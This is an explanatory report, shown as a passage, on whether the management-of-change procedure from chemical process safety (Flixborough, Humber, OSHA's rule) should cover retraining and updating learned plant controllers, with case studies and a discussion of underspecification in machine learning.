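# Management of change from process safety, applied to the retraining and updating of AI models

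## Hazardous plants, learned controllers and the ways a model changes

Process safety is the branch of engineering that aims to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle hazardous materials, such as refineries and chemical works. It is separate from ordinary workplace safety, which covers accidents such as a worker falling from a petrol tank during an inspection. Process safety accidents, such as vapour from a leaking tank catching fire, are much rarer but can kill many people at once, including people outside the site.

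Management of change (MOC) is the written procedure for reviewing, authorising and recording a change to a hazardous plant before making it. Many countries required it after accidents such as the Flixborough explosion of 1974, and engineers designed it for changes to equipment, chemicals and operating conditions. Machine-learning models now help control some plants, and these models also change, either when someone retrains them on newer data or when a supplier installs a new version.

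A plant uses several layers of control to keep temperatures, pressures and levels inside its safe operating limits, the documented bounds within which it may run. In the lowest layer, basic control, a controller compares a sensor reading, such as the level in a vessel, with a target called the set point and adjusts a valve to reduce the difference. Many plants add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sends new set points to the basic controllers. A distributed control system, the plant's central network of control computers, runs these functions and displays them to operators, who monitor them and intervene by hand when the automation performs poorly.

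Operators rely on alarms to know when to step in, and alarms work only if there are few of them. An industry guideline, EEMUA 191, allows an operator at most one alarm every ten minutes in steady running. The control system at the Petromidia refinery in Romania produced more than 2 million alarms a month, according to figures from the supplier Emerson in Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery*. That is about 46 a minute across the site. A clean-up cut the monthly total to under 50,000.

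Interlocks and the safety instrumented system back up the alarms. Interlocks block an action unless certain conditions hold. The safety instrumented system is a separate system that brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed, whatever the controller does. A bad controller can therefore spoil product or repeatedly push the process towards its limits without causing an accident, as long as the safety instrumented system works each time.

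### What makes a controller learned

The standard basic controller is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). It computes the signal $u$ to the valve from the gap $e$ between set point and measurement:

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The first term responds to the present gap, the second to the gap accumulated so far and the third to the speed at which the gap is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants, so anyone can see what a retuning changed by comparing their old and new values.

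A learned controller gets its behaviour from parameters fitted to data or found by trial and error. Giray (2020), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems*, puts the contrast in general terms: in conventional software an engineer writes the rules out as code, whereas a learning algorithm searches a large space of candidate programs for one that scores well on a chosen measure. The plant controllers in the news mostly use reinforcement learning. The algorithm tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a cost for each result, and adjusts a policy, which is a function from the state of the plant to a control action. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the aim as finding the policy that minimises

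$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \phi_t(x_t, u_t, x_{t+1})\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the state (temperatures, concentrations), $u_t$ the control action and $\phi_t$ the cost of that step, for example energy used plus distance from the target. Safety limits enter as a probability: the state must stay in its permitted region with a chance of at least $1-\delta_t$.

The engineer chooses the cost function, the simulator and the data, and the algorithm works out the response. But Bloor and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee that the controlled process will be stable or settle exactly on its set point, both of which plant engineers expect. The usual way of handling constraints also satisfies them only on average, which they consider insufficient for most engineering systems. PID still dominates basic control, and much of the research they survey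 tries to improve PID controllers rather than replace them.

Retraining means fitting the parameters again, usually on newer data, so that a new version replaces the old one. The new policy can respond differently even if the code and the cost function stay the same.

### Two controllers in service

Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known early case. From 2016 a system built by Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind recommended cooling settings, and staff decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the recommendations saved around 40 per cent of the energy used for cooling. In August 2018 Google announced that the system now applied the settings itself in several data centres.

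*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google's AI cooling system worked. Every five minutes, the system sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence and those that broke constraints written by the operators, then chose the action predicted to use the least energy. The control system on site checked that action against its own constraints before carrying it out. Operators could leave AI control at any time, which returned the cooling to conventional rules. Google also deliberately kept the permitted operating range narrow, accepting smaller energy savings as a result.

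At launch the system used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline, and nine months later it used around 30 per cent less. Over roughly the same months the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million, and Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to the extra data. If they are right, Google retrained the networks while the system was controlling the cooling. The eight safeguards they list all monitor or limit the controller as it runs, or hand control back to something simpler, and none covers replacing one model with the next.

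Unlike a data centre, the distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan is a hazardous plant in the sense of process safety. It separates butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. The chemical company JSR owned it until April 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials. Conventional control had never worked for two of the column's valves, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

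JSR and Yokogawa, the supplier of the plant's control system, started work in August 2020 on a reinforcement-learning controller for those two valves. According to Yokogawa (2022), the algorithm learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then checked it against live data and past operating records, including what it would have done when problems occurred, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, adds that operators reviewed the recommendations for six months and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the controller moved the valves itself for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".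 Fixed rules limited its outputs, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed on, and operators could switch it off.

The results are the companies' own claims. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption after almost a year of testing and reported that it ran stably while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. It also reported 40 per cent less steam use than under manual control, but gave no such figure against another automatic controller. Plant staff say the level stays within 5 per cent of its target, and they would like to keep it within 2 per cent. Sakura reports more than four years of routine use without model-related problems.

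The companies' accounts are hard to reconcile on whether the control model changed after a plant shutdown, which matters a good deal for MOC. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. But Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new version of the model, which Yokogawa revised using ENEOS's data, starting up in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown. Perhaps "the same model" means the same design with new parameters, or perhaps these were different shutdowns. A reviewer would want to know whether an old model was used on a changed plant or the plant and model changed at about the same time.

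### How far learned control has spread

Learned controllers have not spread very far in hazardous plants, at least where the model moves the valves. The largest recent example is again from Yokogawa. The company reported that several reinforcement-learning controllers now run the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, after being introduced in three phases (Yokogawa, 2025). It claims that they cut the use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) by 10 to 15 per cent and power by about 5 per cent, but it calls these results initial and says a detailed evaluation is still under way.

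In most other industrial projects, the models only advise operators. Evonik, a German chemical company, runs models at its sites in Marl and Antwerp that recommend operating conditions within seconds, and operators review the recommendations before changing anything. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes automatic transfer to the control system as still in development. A separate Evonik pilot in Singapore with the software firm Imubit is also advisory, according to GlobeNewswire's *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore* (2026). At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, a Honeywell system warns operators of trouble before the alarm. The average warning time was 12 minutes across five forecast events, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*. Advice can still cause harm if operators come to follow it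 without checking, so changes to these models matter too.

Academic evidence is less favourable than the suppliers'. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) finds that most studies test only in simulation. It analyses one that went further, on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. In simulation, the learned controller had a lower operating cost than the rule-based one, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8. In a three-day test on the real network, its cost was higher, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and the supply temperature fell short of target by 3.5 degrees, compared with 1.1 under the rule-based controller. It did slightly better on carbon dioxide. Three days at one site, with different starting conditions for the two controllers, is weak evidence. Still, the cost advantage found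 in simulation did not carry over to the real network, even though the researchers had calibrated their simulator against the real plant.

### Four ways a model changes

The simplest way to change a model is manual retraining. Somebody decides that the model needs replacing, fits a new version, tests it and installs it, as Yokogawa did at Yokkaichi in 2022. Lademann and colleagues note that new components, worn equipment or a new energy tariff may require engineers to adapt the simulator and retrain the controller, often with a new search for the learning algorithm's settings.

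In automatic retraining, software starts the job on a schedule, when enough new data has arrived, or when monitoring detects drift, meaning that live data no longer resembles the data the model was trained on. KodeKloud, a training company, says in its guide *CI/CD for machine learning* that banks often retrain fraud models weekly. Published accounts from process plants are much vaguer. In Zawya's *Emerson and Aramco deploy AI solution aimed at higher refinery yield volume*, Emerson lists "automating model updates" among the benefits Aramco seeks from its refinery models, but those models are used for planning and do not operate valves. Neither Yokogawa nor ENEOS describes automatic retraining of the Yokkaichi controller.

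Continuous online adaptation goes further, because the parameters keep changing while the controller runs, so there may be no separate versions to compare. For plants this is still mostly research. Bloor and colleagues cite a bioprocess study in which a policy was trained on an approximate model and then kept learning on the process itself, batch by batch. In another study they cite, a learning algorithm keeps correcting the model inside a conventional controller as the catalyst ages. Lademann and colleagues think online learning is feasible on their heating network, but only with methods that let the controller explore safely, and they leave it to future work.

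The fourth is the pushed update, a new version that the supplier installs or switches on without the operator starting it. Cloud-based control makes this technically easy because the model sits outside the plant. Google was both supplier and operator, but at most plants these are separate companies.

### Inside an automated retraining pipeline

An automated retraining pipeline is software that collects data, retrains a model, tests it and puts it into service with little or no human action. The practice comes from online services and banking. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a widely used reference document, calls the retraining part "continuous training". In a fully automated version, the steps are as follows.

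1. Data. The software gathers new records from the running system and checks them for missing values, wrong formats and unusual statistics. People chose the sensors and wrote the checks when they built the pipeline. Nobody looks at this particular batch.

2. Training. A trigger fires and the software fits the parameters again. KodeKloud's advice is to make this "a pipeline run, not a person remembering to do it".

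3. Release gate. The software scores the new version on test data, often beside the version in service, and lets it through if it meets a threshold. People set the threshold earlier. This step replaces the most human judgement: Google's guidance, which MLOps Community quotes, speaks of automating steps "that are manually done before deployment by data scientists".

4. Deployment. The software records the new version in a model registry, a catalogue of versions, and puts it into service. MLflow's *Model Deployment Pipelines* describes cautious ways of doing this. In a shadow release the new model receives live inputs but its outputs have no effect. In a canary release it handles a small share of the traffic first. A team can require a person's approval between registry and service, or leave that out.

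5. Monitoring. The software watches inputs and results, and can alert a person, restore the previous version or start again at step 1. Park and Paul (2021), in *Continuous Adaptation for Machine Learning System to Data Changes*, built a small example of this loop, in which continuous evaluation of the model in service leads to retraining and redeployment when the data have changed.

Some of these release practices suit a plant better than others. A canary release lets a web service send one customer in a hundred to a new model, but a single distillation column can't be divided this way, so the practice has no obvious equivalent there. A shadow release resembles the months at Yokkaichi when the controller only advised, though a deployment pipeline may allow only hours for it. Restoring the old version is quick in both settings, but it does not undo what the new one has already done to the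 contents of the column.

People do most of their work on such a pipeline before it first runs, when they choose the data, triggers and thresholds. After that, a new version can enter service without anyone having proposed it, whereas MOC begins when someone must ask permission to change something. Does a procedure designed for pipes and valves work for these changes?

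## How management of change arose and how it works

Management of change owes much of its present form to an accident at the Nypro chemical works near Flixborough, England. In March 1974 staff fitted a temporary pipe at the plant. Two months later it ruptured, and the explosion that followed killed 28 people. The fullest account is the official inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975).

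### The by-pass at Flixborough

Nypro made caprolactam, the raw material for one kind of nylon. One section of the works blew air through hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, in a chain of six reactors. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid ran downhill through pipes 28 inches wide. Every connection included a bellows, a flexible corrugated section that let the steel expand as it heated. The liquid leaving the last reactor was still about 94 per cent cyclohexane, so the plant had to circulate large quantities of it, at 155°C and a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm², nearly nine times atmospheric pressure.

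On the evening of 27 March, staff found cyclohexane leaking from reactor 5, and the next morning they found a vertical crack about six feet long. The crack came from the improvised practice of diluting small leaks with cooling water. The water contained nitrates, which can crack steel that is under stress. Nypro's management had not known this.

Six people met that morning and decided to take reactor 5 out for inspection, connect reactor 4 to reactor 6 with a by-pass pipe and restart with the remaining five reactors. The inquiry could not establish who had suggested the by-pass. It found that only the area engineer, Mr Blackman, was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew why reactor 5 had cracked or had checked the others for the same fault. Everyone at the meeting, including Blackman, considered the connection a "routine plumbing job", and nobody noticed that the openings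 on the two reactors were at different heights.

Nobody on site had both the training and the authority to correct them. The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in the year, and Nypro had not yet replaced him. The man coordinating the department in the meantime had an electrical background, and the inquiry thought the company should never have asked him to take on that role. The two most senior managers were chemical engineers.

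The largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches wide. Staff calculated that it would carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size would withstand the working pressure. But the openings were at different heights, so the pipe had to be a dog-leg. The only drawing of it was in chalk on the workshop floor. The workshop welded it from three lengths of pipe and fitted it between two of the existing bellows.

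The bend mattered because of the forces involved. Liquid under pressure pushes on a bellows with a force equal to the pressure times the area:

$$F = pA$$

The bellows were at least 28 inches (71 cm) across, and the inquiry put the thrust at some 38 tonnes. On a straight pipe, the thrusts at the two ends act along the same line and only squeeze the pipe. On a dog-leg they are offset, so they also tend to turn it. This pushes the bellows sideways, which they cannot safely withstand. The bellows manufacturer's guide clearly warned against using two bellows out of line without proper support, and a British Standard required engineers to guide and anchor such pipes. Nobody consulted either document. Blackman sketched a support fixed to the reactor plinth, but nobody built it and he did not insist. The pipe rested on four scaffold poles, which could carry its weight during assembly but did not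 hold it down or stop it moving sideways.

By 4 a.m. on 1 April the plant was running again, less than five days after the leak. Before the restart, staff had filled the system with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm² to look for leaks. They found one in an early test, rewelded the pipe and tested it again. But these tests did little to show whether the pipework was strong enough, because the pressure could reach 11 kg/cm² before the safety valves opened. A test to the British Standard would have gone above 11 kg/cm², and the inquiry thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the by-pass and averted the disaster.

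The by-pass worked without trouble for two months, though one witness saw it lift slightly off its supports under pressure. On 29 May staff shut the plant down to repair a leak elsewhere, and early on Saturday 1 June they began to restart it. During a restart the pressure rose as the liquid warmed, and operators released any excess by hand. Each release wasted nitrogen, which was in short supply, so they had a reason to vent sparingly. That morning the pressure reached 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm². Nobody knows exactly what happened on the afternoon shift, because the explosion killed all 18 people in the control room and destroyed the instruments. The inquiry concluded that the by-pass was exposed to more severe pressure and temperature than ever before, though no more severe than careful operators could be expected to allow. It gave way, and at about 4.53 p.m. the escaping vapour exploded. The blast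 damaged 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories.

The immediate cause is still somewhat disputed. Investigators also found a 50-inch split in an 8-inch pipe close to the by-pass. Experts acting for the insurers argued that this smaller pipe had failed first and that a small explosion had then brought down the by-pass. The inquiry rejected this theory because it needed a long chain of unlikely events, though it admitted that its own explanation was also improbable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, writes in *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* that a fire on the 8-inch pipe may have caused the by-pass to rupture. If so, a properly designed by-pass might not have prevented the disaster, and Flixborough is weaker evidence for reviewing changes than people usually assume, although the by-pass was faulty in either case.

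### From recommendation to legal duty

The inquiry's main lesson was that a modification had destroyed the integrity of a well-designed plant. It recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain every modification to the same standard as the original plant. It also recommended that, after any significant modification to a pressurised system containing hazardous materials, a competent person inspect and test the system before it goes back into use. While a post is vacant, the inquiry said, companies should take special care over decisions its holder would normally make.

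The inquiry cleared the managers of knowingly taking a risk but thought their wish to resume production had led them to overlook the problems. Waiting to inspect the other reactors would have kept the plant shut for several more days, and the inquiry believed that someone would then have spotted at least some of the faults in the by-pass. A compulsory review can help in the same way, simply by making people wait.

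Turney's *Lessons for Managers and Engineers Today*, written fifty years after the explosion, credits it with a major change in the design, operation and regulation of hazardous plants. It was one of the accidents behind the Seveso Directive, the European law on major chemical hazards. The United States acted later, after accidents such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, concluded that its existing standards dealt mainly with everyday exposure to chemicals and did not cover the precautions needed to prevent large accidental releases.

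OSHA proposed a rule on process safety management in July 1990. Four months later Congress ordered it to issue one with at least 14 elements, including written procedures for managing change and a safety review before new or modified equipment starts up. The final version, OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), took effect that May. OSHA called managing change one of the most important parts of the programme because many of the incidents it had reviewed resulted from some change to the process, and it gave Flixborough as an example.

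An earlier OSHA report had warned that detailed technical specifications "tend to freeze technology". The rule therefore lists what an employer must consider and mostly lets the employer choose the method. This makes the rule easier to apply to equipment nobody had thought of in 1992, but a thin review can produce paperwork similar to that of a thorough one.

### The US rule, applied to the by-pass

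Paragraph (l) of the rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), requires employers to write and follow procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and changes to facilities that affect a hazardous process. The draft rule did not include procedures in that list. OSHA added them after Air Products, a chemical company, argued that a change to operating instructions deserved the same scrutiny as a change to piping. The list does not include staffing, so the departure of Nypro's works engineer would not have been an obvious trigger for these procedures.

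Replacement in kind is exempt from management of change. OSHA's draft used the phrase without defining it, and the oil company Exxon pointed out that readers might take it to mean the same brand and model. Exxon proposed "a replacement which satisfies the design specifications", and OSHA agreed to put a definition in the final rule. A plant can therefore install a pump from a different maker without a review if the pump meets the design specification. The by-pass clearly does not qualify, since a bent pipe 20 inches wide does not meet the design specification of a reactor. It is harder to say how the exemption applies to a retrained model.

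Once a change falls under the rule, the employer's procedures must make sure that staff address five matters before making it.

1. The technical basis for the change. This covers the reason for the change and the grounds for thinking the design will work. Nypro's reason was clear enough, since it wanted to keep producing without reactor 5. Its grounds were a flow calculation and a strength calculation for a straight pipe. To complete this step honestly, someone would have had to draw the pipe as it would be built, and the drawing would have shown the bend.

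2. The impact on safety and health. The rule does not say how to assess this. A common method is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team takes each part of the process and asks what would follow from a deviation such as more pressure, less flow or reverse flow. For the by-pass, "more pressure" would have been revealing. During a start-up the pressure could rise to 11 kg/cm² before the safety valves opened, so would the pipe hold at 11? Nypro had no calculation or test that could answer that. The team might also have asked whether the other reactors had the same crack.

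3. Changes to operating procedures. At least one technician was used to letting the pressure climb to 9.1 or 9.2 during start-up before he vented it. In the original plant that was harmless. With the by-pass in place it was not, and operators would have needed a lower limit until someone fitted a stronger pipe.

4. The time period. For a temporary change, the plant has to decide how long it may stay. When the time runs out, someone must remove the change or justify keeping it. The by-pass stayed in service for two months, and in that time nobody inspected it closely.

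5. Authorisation. The plant must settle who has to approve the change, but the rule does not specify a post or a qualification. The managers who met on 28 March had the authority to approve the by-pass, and their signatures on a form would not have made it any stronger. What they lacked was a mechanical engineer. Nypro had in fact told its staff that they could consult one, a Mr Hughes, who worked for a subsidiary of the National Coal Board, one of Nypro's owners. Nobody asked him about the by-pass. He told the inquiry that he would have insisted on examining the other reactors before any restart. If Nypro had required approval from a qualified mechanical engineer, the question would have gone to him.

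The employer must then inform and train everyone whose work the change affects before the changed part of the plant starts up. Some companies wanted to limit this duty to the people who operate the process. OSHA refused, because a maintenance worker or contractor who doesn't know about a change may cause an accident by doing the job in the usual way. At Flixborough, training would have helped only if the earlier steps had worked, because nobody knew the by-pass was weak and so nobody could have warned the operators.

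Finally, the employer must update the operating procedures and the process safety information wherever the change affects them. The process safety information is the plant's record of its chemicals, technology, equipment and safe operating limits. The by-pass would have altered the equipment record and probably the limits.

### The check before start-up and the five-yearly renewal

A modification that is significant enough to alter the process safety information also triggers a pre-startup safety review. This takes place after construction and before any hazardous chemical enters the process. It has to confirm that:

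- the construction matches the design specifications;
- safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate;
- the modification has met the management of change requirements;
- every operator involved has completed the training.

Some companies had worried that trivial modifications would need this review, and OSHA replied that it had never meant to include them. It also clarified that a new plant needs a complete hazard analysis before start-up, but a modified plant does not need a complete new analysis, because the management of change procedure should already have dealt with the hazards.

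The Flixborough by-pass shows why the comparison with a design is essential. The inquiry praised its accurate dimensions and sound welds, so an inspector who checked only the workmanship would have passed it. Checking it against the specification, as the pre-startup list requires, would have revealed that there wasn't one.

The last safeguard is the process hazard analysis, a study of the whole process and what could go wrong in it. The rule requires employers to carry one out and to update and revalidate it at least every five years. A five-yearly review would have come far too late for the by-pass, but it gives a team the chance to look at the plant as it now is. Reviews of individual changes can miss the combined effect of several small ones.

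### The present law

These duties still apply to American plants that handle more than set quantities of listed chemicals. An Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule, 40 CFR 68.75, imposes the same management of change steps on many of these plants. OSHA aims to protect workers, while EPA's programme also protects the public and the environment.

In February 2026 EPA proposed to withdraw or soften several additions it made to its programme in 2024. The proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), does not list management of change among these provisions. It does list some related duties, including those on process safety information and on recording why a company declined a safety recommendation, so it could affect the records that a reviewer relies on. One of its stated aims is to bring EPA's requirements back into line with OSHA's, which suggests that the shared text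 on managing change will stay. EPA held a public hearing on 10 March and took comments until 10 April. The proposal has no legal effect unless EPA adopts it as a final rule.

### How the procedure fails in working plants

The Flixborough inquiry thought such a combination of errors "very unlikely ever to be repeated". An explosion at the Humber oil refinery 27 years after Flixborough showed that a much less dramatic change could be missed even where a procedure existed (HSE, *Public Report of the Fire and Explosion at the ConocoPhillips Humber Refinery*).

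Soon after one of the refinery's gas plants began operating, salts started to clog its heat exchangers. Around November 1981 the company, then called Conoco, decided to dissolve the salts by injecting water into a six-inch pipe that carried gas from the top of a distillation column. Staff connected the water to an existing one-inch vent, which meant little or no lost production. They fitted nothing to disperse the water, so it entered as a jet, 67 centimetres upstream of a right-angle bend. The company's procedure at the time called for a technical memorandum, which would have given specialists from several disciplines a chance to assess the idea, but nobody wrote one, and HSE thought the work had the hallmarks of a "quick fix".

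The gas contained corrosive substances, but a coating of iron sulphide had formed inside the pipe and protected the steel. At the bend, the water washed this coating away. The bare steel then corroded, and over the years the wall shrank from 7 or 8 millimetres to 0.3 at its thinnest point.

Staff had several later chances to notice. The water had run continuously since the early 1980s, and in 1995 the refinery decided to use it only intermittently. It did not put that decision through management of change either, so nobody considered its effect on corrosion. In February 2000 someone filled in a change form to enlarge the opening that fed water to the injection point. Because of confusion about the size of the old opening, the new one reduced the flow. The review did not consider the water's effect on the pipe downstream. The water went back to running continuously some time in 2000 or early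 2001, but HSE could not find a more precise date.

The poor records then led to missed inspections, and nobody checked the bend in 20 years. In 1992 the company warned in a bulletin that carbon steel pipes near water injection points were vulnerable. The refinery's corrosion engineer checked the points in continuous use, but this injection point was missing from the inspection department's database and staff thought it was out of service. Inspectors found pitting at the injection point in 1994 and recommended frequent checks, which never happened. By 1996 the inspection department wrongly believed the point had been sealed off.

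It burst on 16 April 2001, and the gas exploded 20 to 30 seconds later. Nobody died, largely because it was Easter Monday and close to a shift change. About 185 people were on site instead of the usual 800, and most were indoors. A court later fined the company £800,000 for safety breaches connected with the explosion.

At Flixborough a qualified engineer could have seen the danger from a drawing. At Humber staff made a small change to a sound pipe, and the harm took two decades to develop, so a pre-startup check in 1981 would probably have found nothing wrong with the steel. To prevent the accident, someone had to ask what a jet of water would do to the bend over the years, then make sure the injection point was recorded and the bend inspected. If the hazard analysis had been renewed every five years, the team would have revisited it several times, but this could have helped only if they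 had known about the water and how often it ran.

HSE also missed the problem when it audited the refinery's control of corrosion in 1996. It made 12 recommendations but judged that the company had "a well-developed safety management system". After the explosion, HSE concluded that the company had failed to manage safety to its own standards for some of the five years since the audit.

A plant can also review a change and still miss the hazard. In 2001 the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, added valves to two heat exchangers so that one could stand idle while the other ran. The valves could also cut off the idle exchanger from the pressure relief device. This hazard remained until June 2013, when the idle exchanger ruptured and the resulting explosion killed two workers. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents, found failings in the plant's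 management of change, its pre-startup review and its hazard analyses.

Cases like these show how reviews fail, but not how often. Investigators start from an explosion, so they rarely hear of changes that skipped review and did no harm, or of dangerous ones that a reviewer stopped. In 1992 OSHA predicted that mandatory standards would reduce deaths and injuries. Testing that prediction for management of change alone would be difficult, because the same rule imposed more than a dozen duties together on every covered plant, which left no obvious group for comparison. Major accidents are also too rare for one company to learn much from its own record.

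EPA now cites a lack of specific data on accident reduction as one reason for removing some of its newer requirements, and a critic could say the same of management of change. The best argument for the procedure is that investigators of the accidents described here could identify specific questions a competent reviewer would have asked. Auditors can more easily measure how many changes escape review than how many accidents the reviews prevent. They can sample completed maintenance jobs and count how many of those that altered the plant have a change form.

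## Whether a retrained model counts as a change

The management of change procedure starts only if someone recognises a change. *Replacement in Kind* (AXA XL Risk Consulting, 2020) describes recognising change as one of the more basic problems in managing it. Staff at a large site do so much maintenance that the procedure would soon break down if they sent every job through it, so they need to screen out jobs that change nothing important. They do this mainly through the exemption for replacement in kind. If a retrained model qualifies for that exemption, nobody has to review its hazards, approve it or record it under this procedure.

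### The replacement-in-kind test

The final definition in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires the replacement to satisfy the design specification, almost word for word as Exxon proposed. AXA XL Risk Consulting, which advises insured companies on preventing losses, says such a replacement is exempt because it "does not change the hazards in kind or degree".

For a pump, that inference usually holds, because the specification covers capacity, materials, seals and pressure rating, which determine most of what the pump can do to the process. There are exceptions even for simple equipment, and one of AXA's examples is a valve whose stem rises as it opens. If the operating procedure tells operators to open the valve by a set number of turns, fitting a valve without a rising stem is a change. AXA therefore wants the person who decides whether a replacement counts as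 a change to know about factors missing from the specification, as well as the specification itself.

In two of AXA's other examples, moving an identical control format to different but equivalent computer hardware is a replacement in kind, while switching an advanced process control strategy on or off is a change. A retrained model falls somewhere between these because the strategy stays on and the code is identical, but the numbers that determine every action are new.

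The answer also depends on which definition of replacement in kind applies. OSHAcademy's *Introduction to SEMS II*, a training course on the US offshore rules, describes it as swapping one component for another "with the same performance capabilities". A new model with the same test score could arguably meet that description. For safety instrumented systems, the American standard ANSI/ISA-84, as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, explains the term as "like for like". That is much harder to say of a model with different parameters.

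### What OSHA says about software

Appendix C to the rule, OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes, just before changes in alarms and interlocks. This makes it hard to argue that management of change applies only to pipes and vessels. But the appendix is advisory and does not add to or reduce the duties in the rule. It also does not define a program revision.

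Retraining a learned controller seems better understood as a revision of its program, even though the code stays the same and only a file of numbers changes. A literal reading would exclude it, but those numbers, the model's parameters, take the place of written rules, and an engineer who replaced all the rules in a control program would certainly have revised it. The retrained model could still be exempt as a replacement in kind, which OSHA excludes from its description of change, so someone must still check whether it satisfies the design specification.

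### The arguments for and against exemption

Suppose a plant retrains a controller every month on newer data, with the same code, architecture (the layout of the neural network) and settings. The new version meets the specification, which names the inputs, the architecture, the cost function and the minimum score for release. A supporter of exemption would say that the plant has already approved the pipeline, just as it might approve a type of pump, and that each new model is another unit of the same type. Monthly reviews might also become so routine that people sign them without reading them. Waiting also carries a risk because the old model may suit the plant less well as equipment wears.

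Bradley's *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs* gives this view some support. It is a trade magazine article that offers advice rather than evidence, but it addresses almost the same question. Bradley thinks that retraining on fresh data from the same underlying distribution typically needs only a focused check against the original acceptance criteria. However, he does not exempt such retraining from review. He describes any update to a model's parameters as functionally a new model, and he wants a record of every change, including those that need no retesting.

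The main argument against exemption is that this kind of specification doesn't determine the model's behaviour, so a retrained model can meet it and still change the hazards. The specification describes how engineers made the model and how well it scored on average. A comparable specification for a pump would give the factory and the average test result but leave out the pressure rating.

AXA also points out that the exemption is paradoxical, because it lets staff skip a review, but someone has to review the job to know that it qualifies. It suggests keeping a list of jobs that reviewers have already accepted and exempting any new job that is identical to one on the list. This works for a filter or a standard pump but less well for retraining, because the same pipeline can produce a model that behaves differently each time.

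### Underspecification

This problem is known as underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give the standard account in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same error on ordinary test data. Arbitrary details then determine which model it returns, such as the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting parameters or the order of the training data.

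Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average time $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

Early data determine only this difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ per day with $D = 10$ days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, and less than 5 per cent in the second. More early data of the same kind would not help distinguish them.

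Process plants may have the same problem. Operators and controllers work to keep a plant near its set points, so most of its records describe steady running. Two models can give nearly the same outputs on those records but respond differently when a pump trips. A release gate that uses test data from the same records can't detect this difference.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested larger models by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a weak predictor of its accuracy on the distorted ones, so choosing the best scorer would not have solved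 the problem.

The spread was narrower on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, where the standard deviation was only about twice that on the ordinary test. But even with similar overall scores, two copies gave different answers on an average of 50.9 per cent of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 16.0 per cent of the ordinary ones.

A medical example is closer to replacing a sensor in a plant. The researchers trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The versions varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Two of them had similar confidence levels on photographs from the familiar cameras but noticeably different levels on those from the new one.

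Later studies have found the same pattern:

- *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that starting parameters and data order made no difference to accuracy on familiar data. On unfamiliar data they often shifted accuracy by at least 10 per cent, and in the most extreme case by more than 90 per cent.
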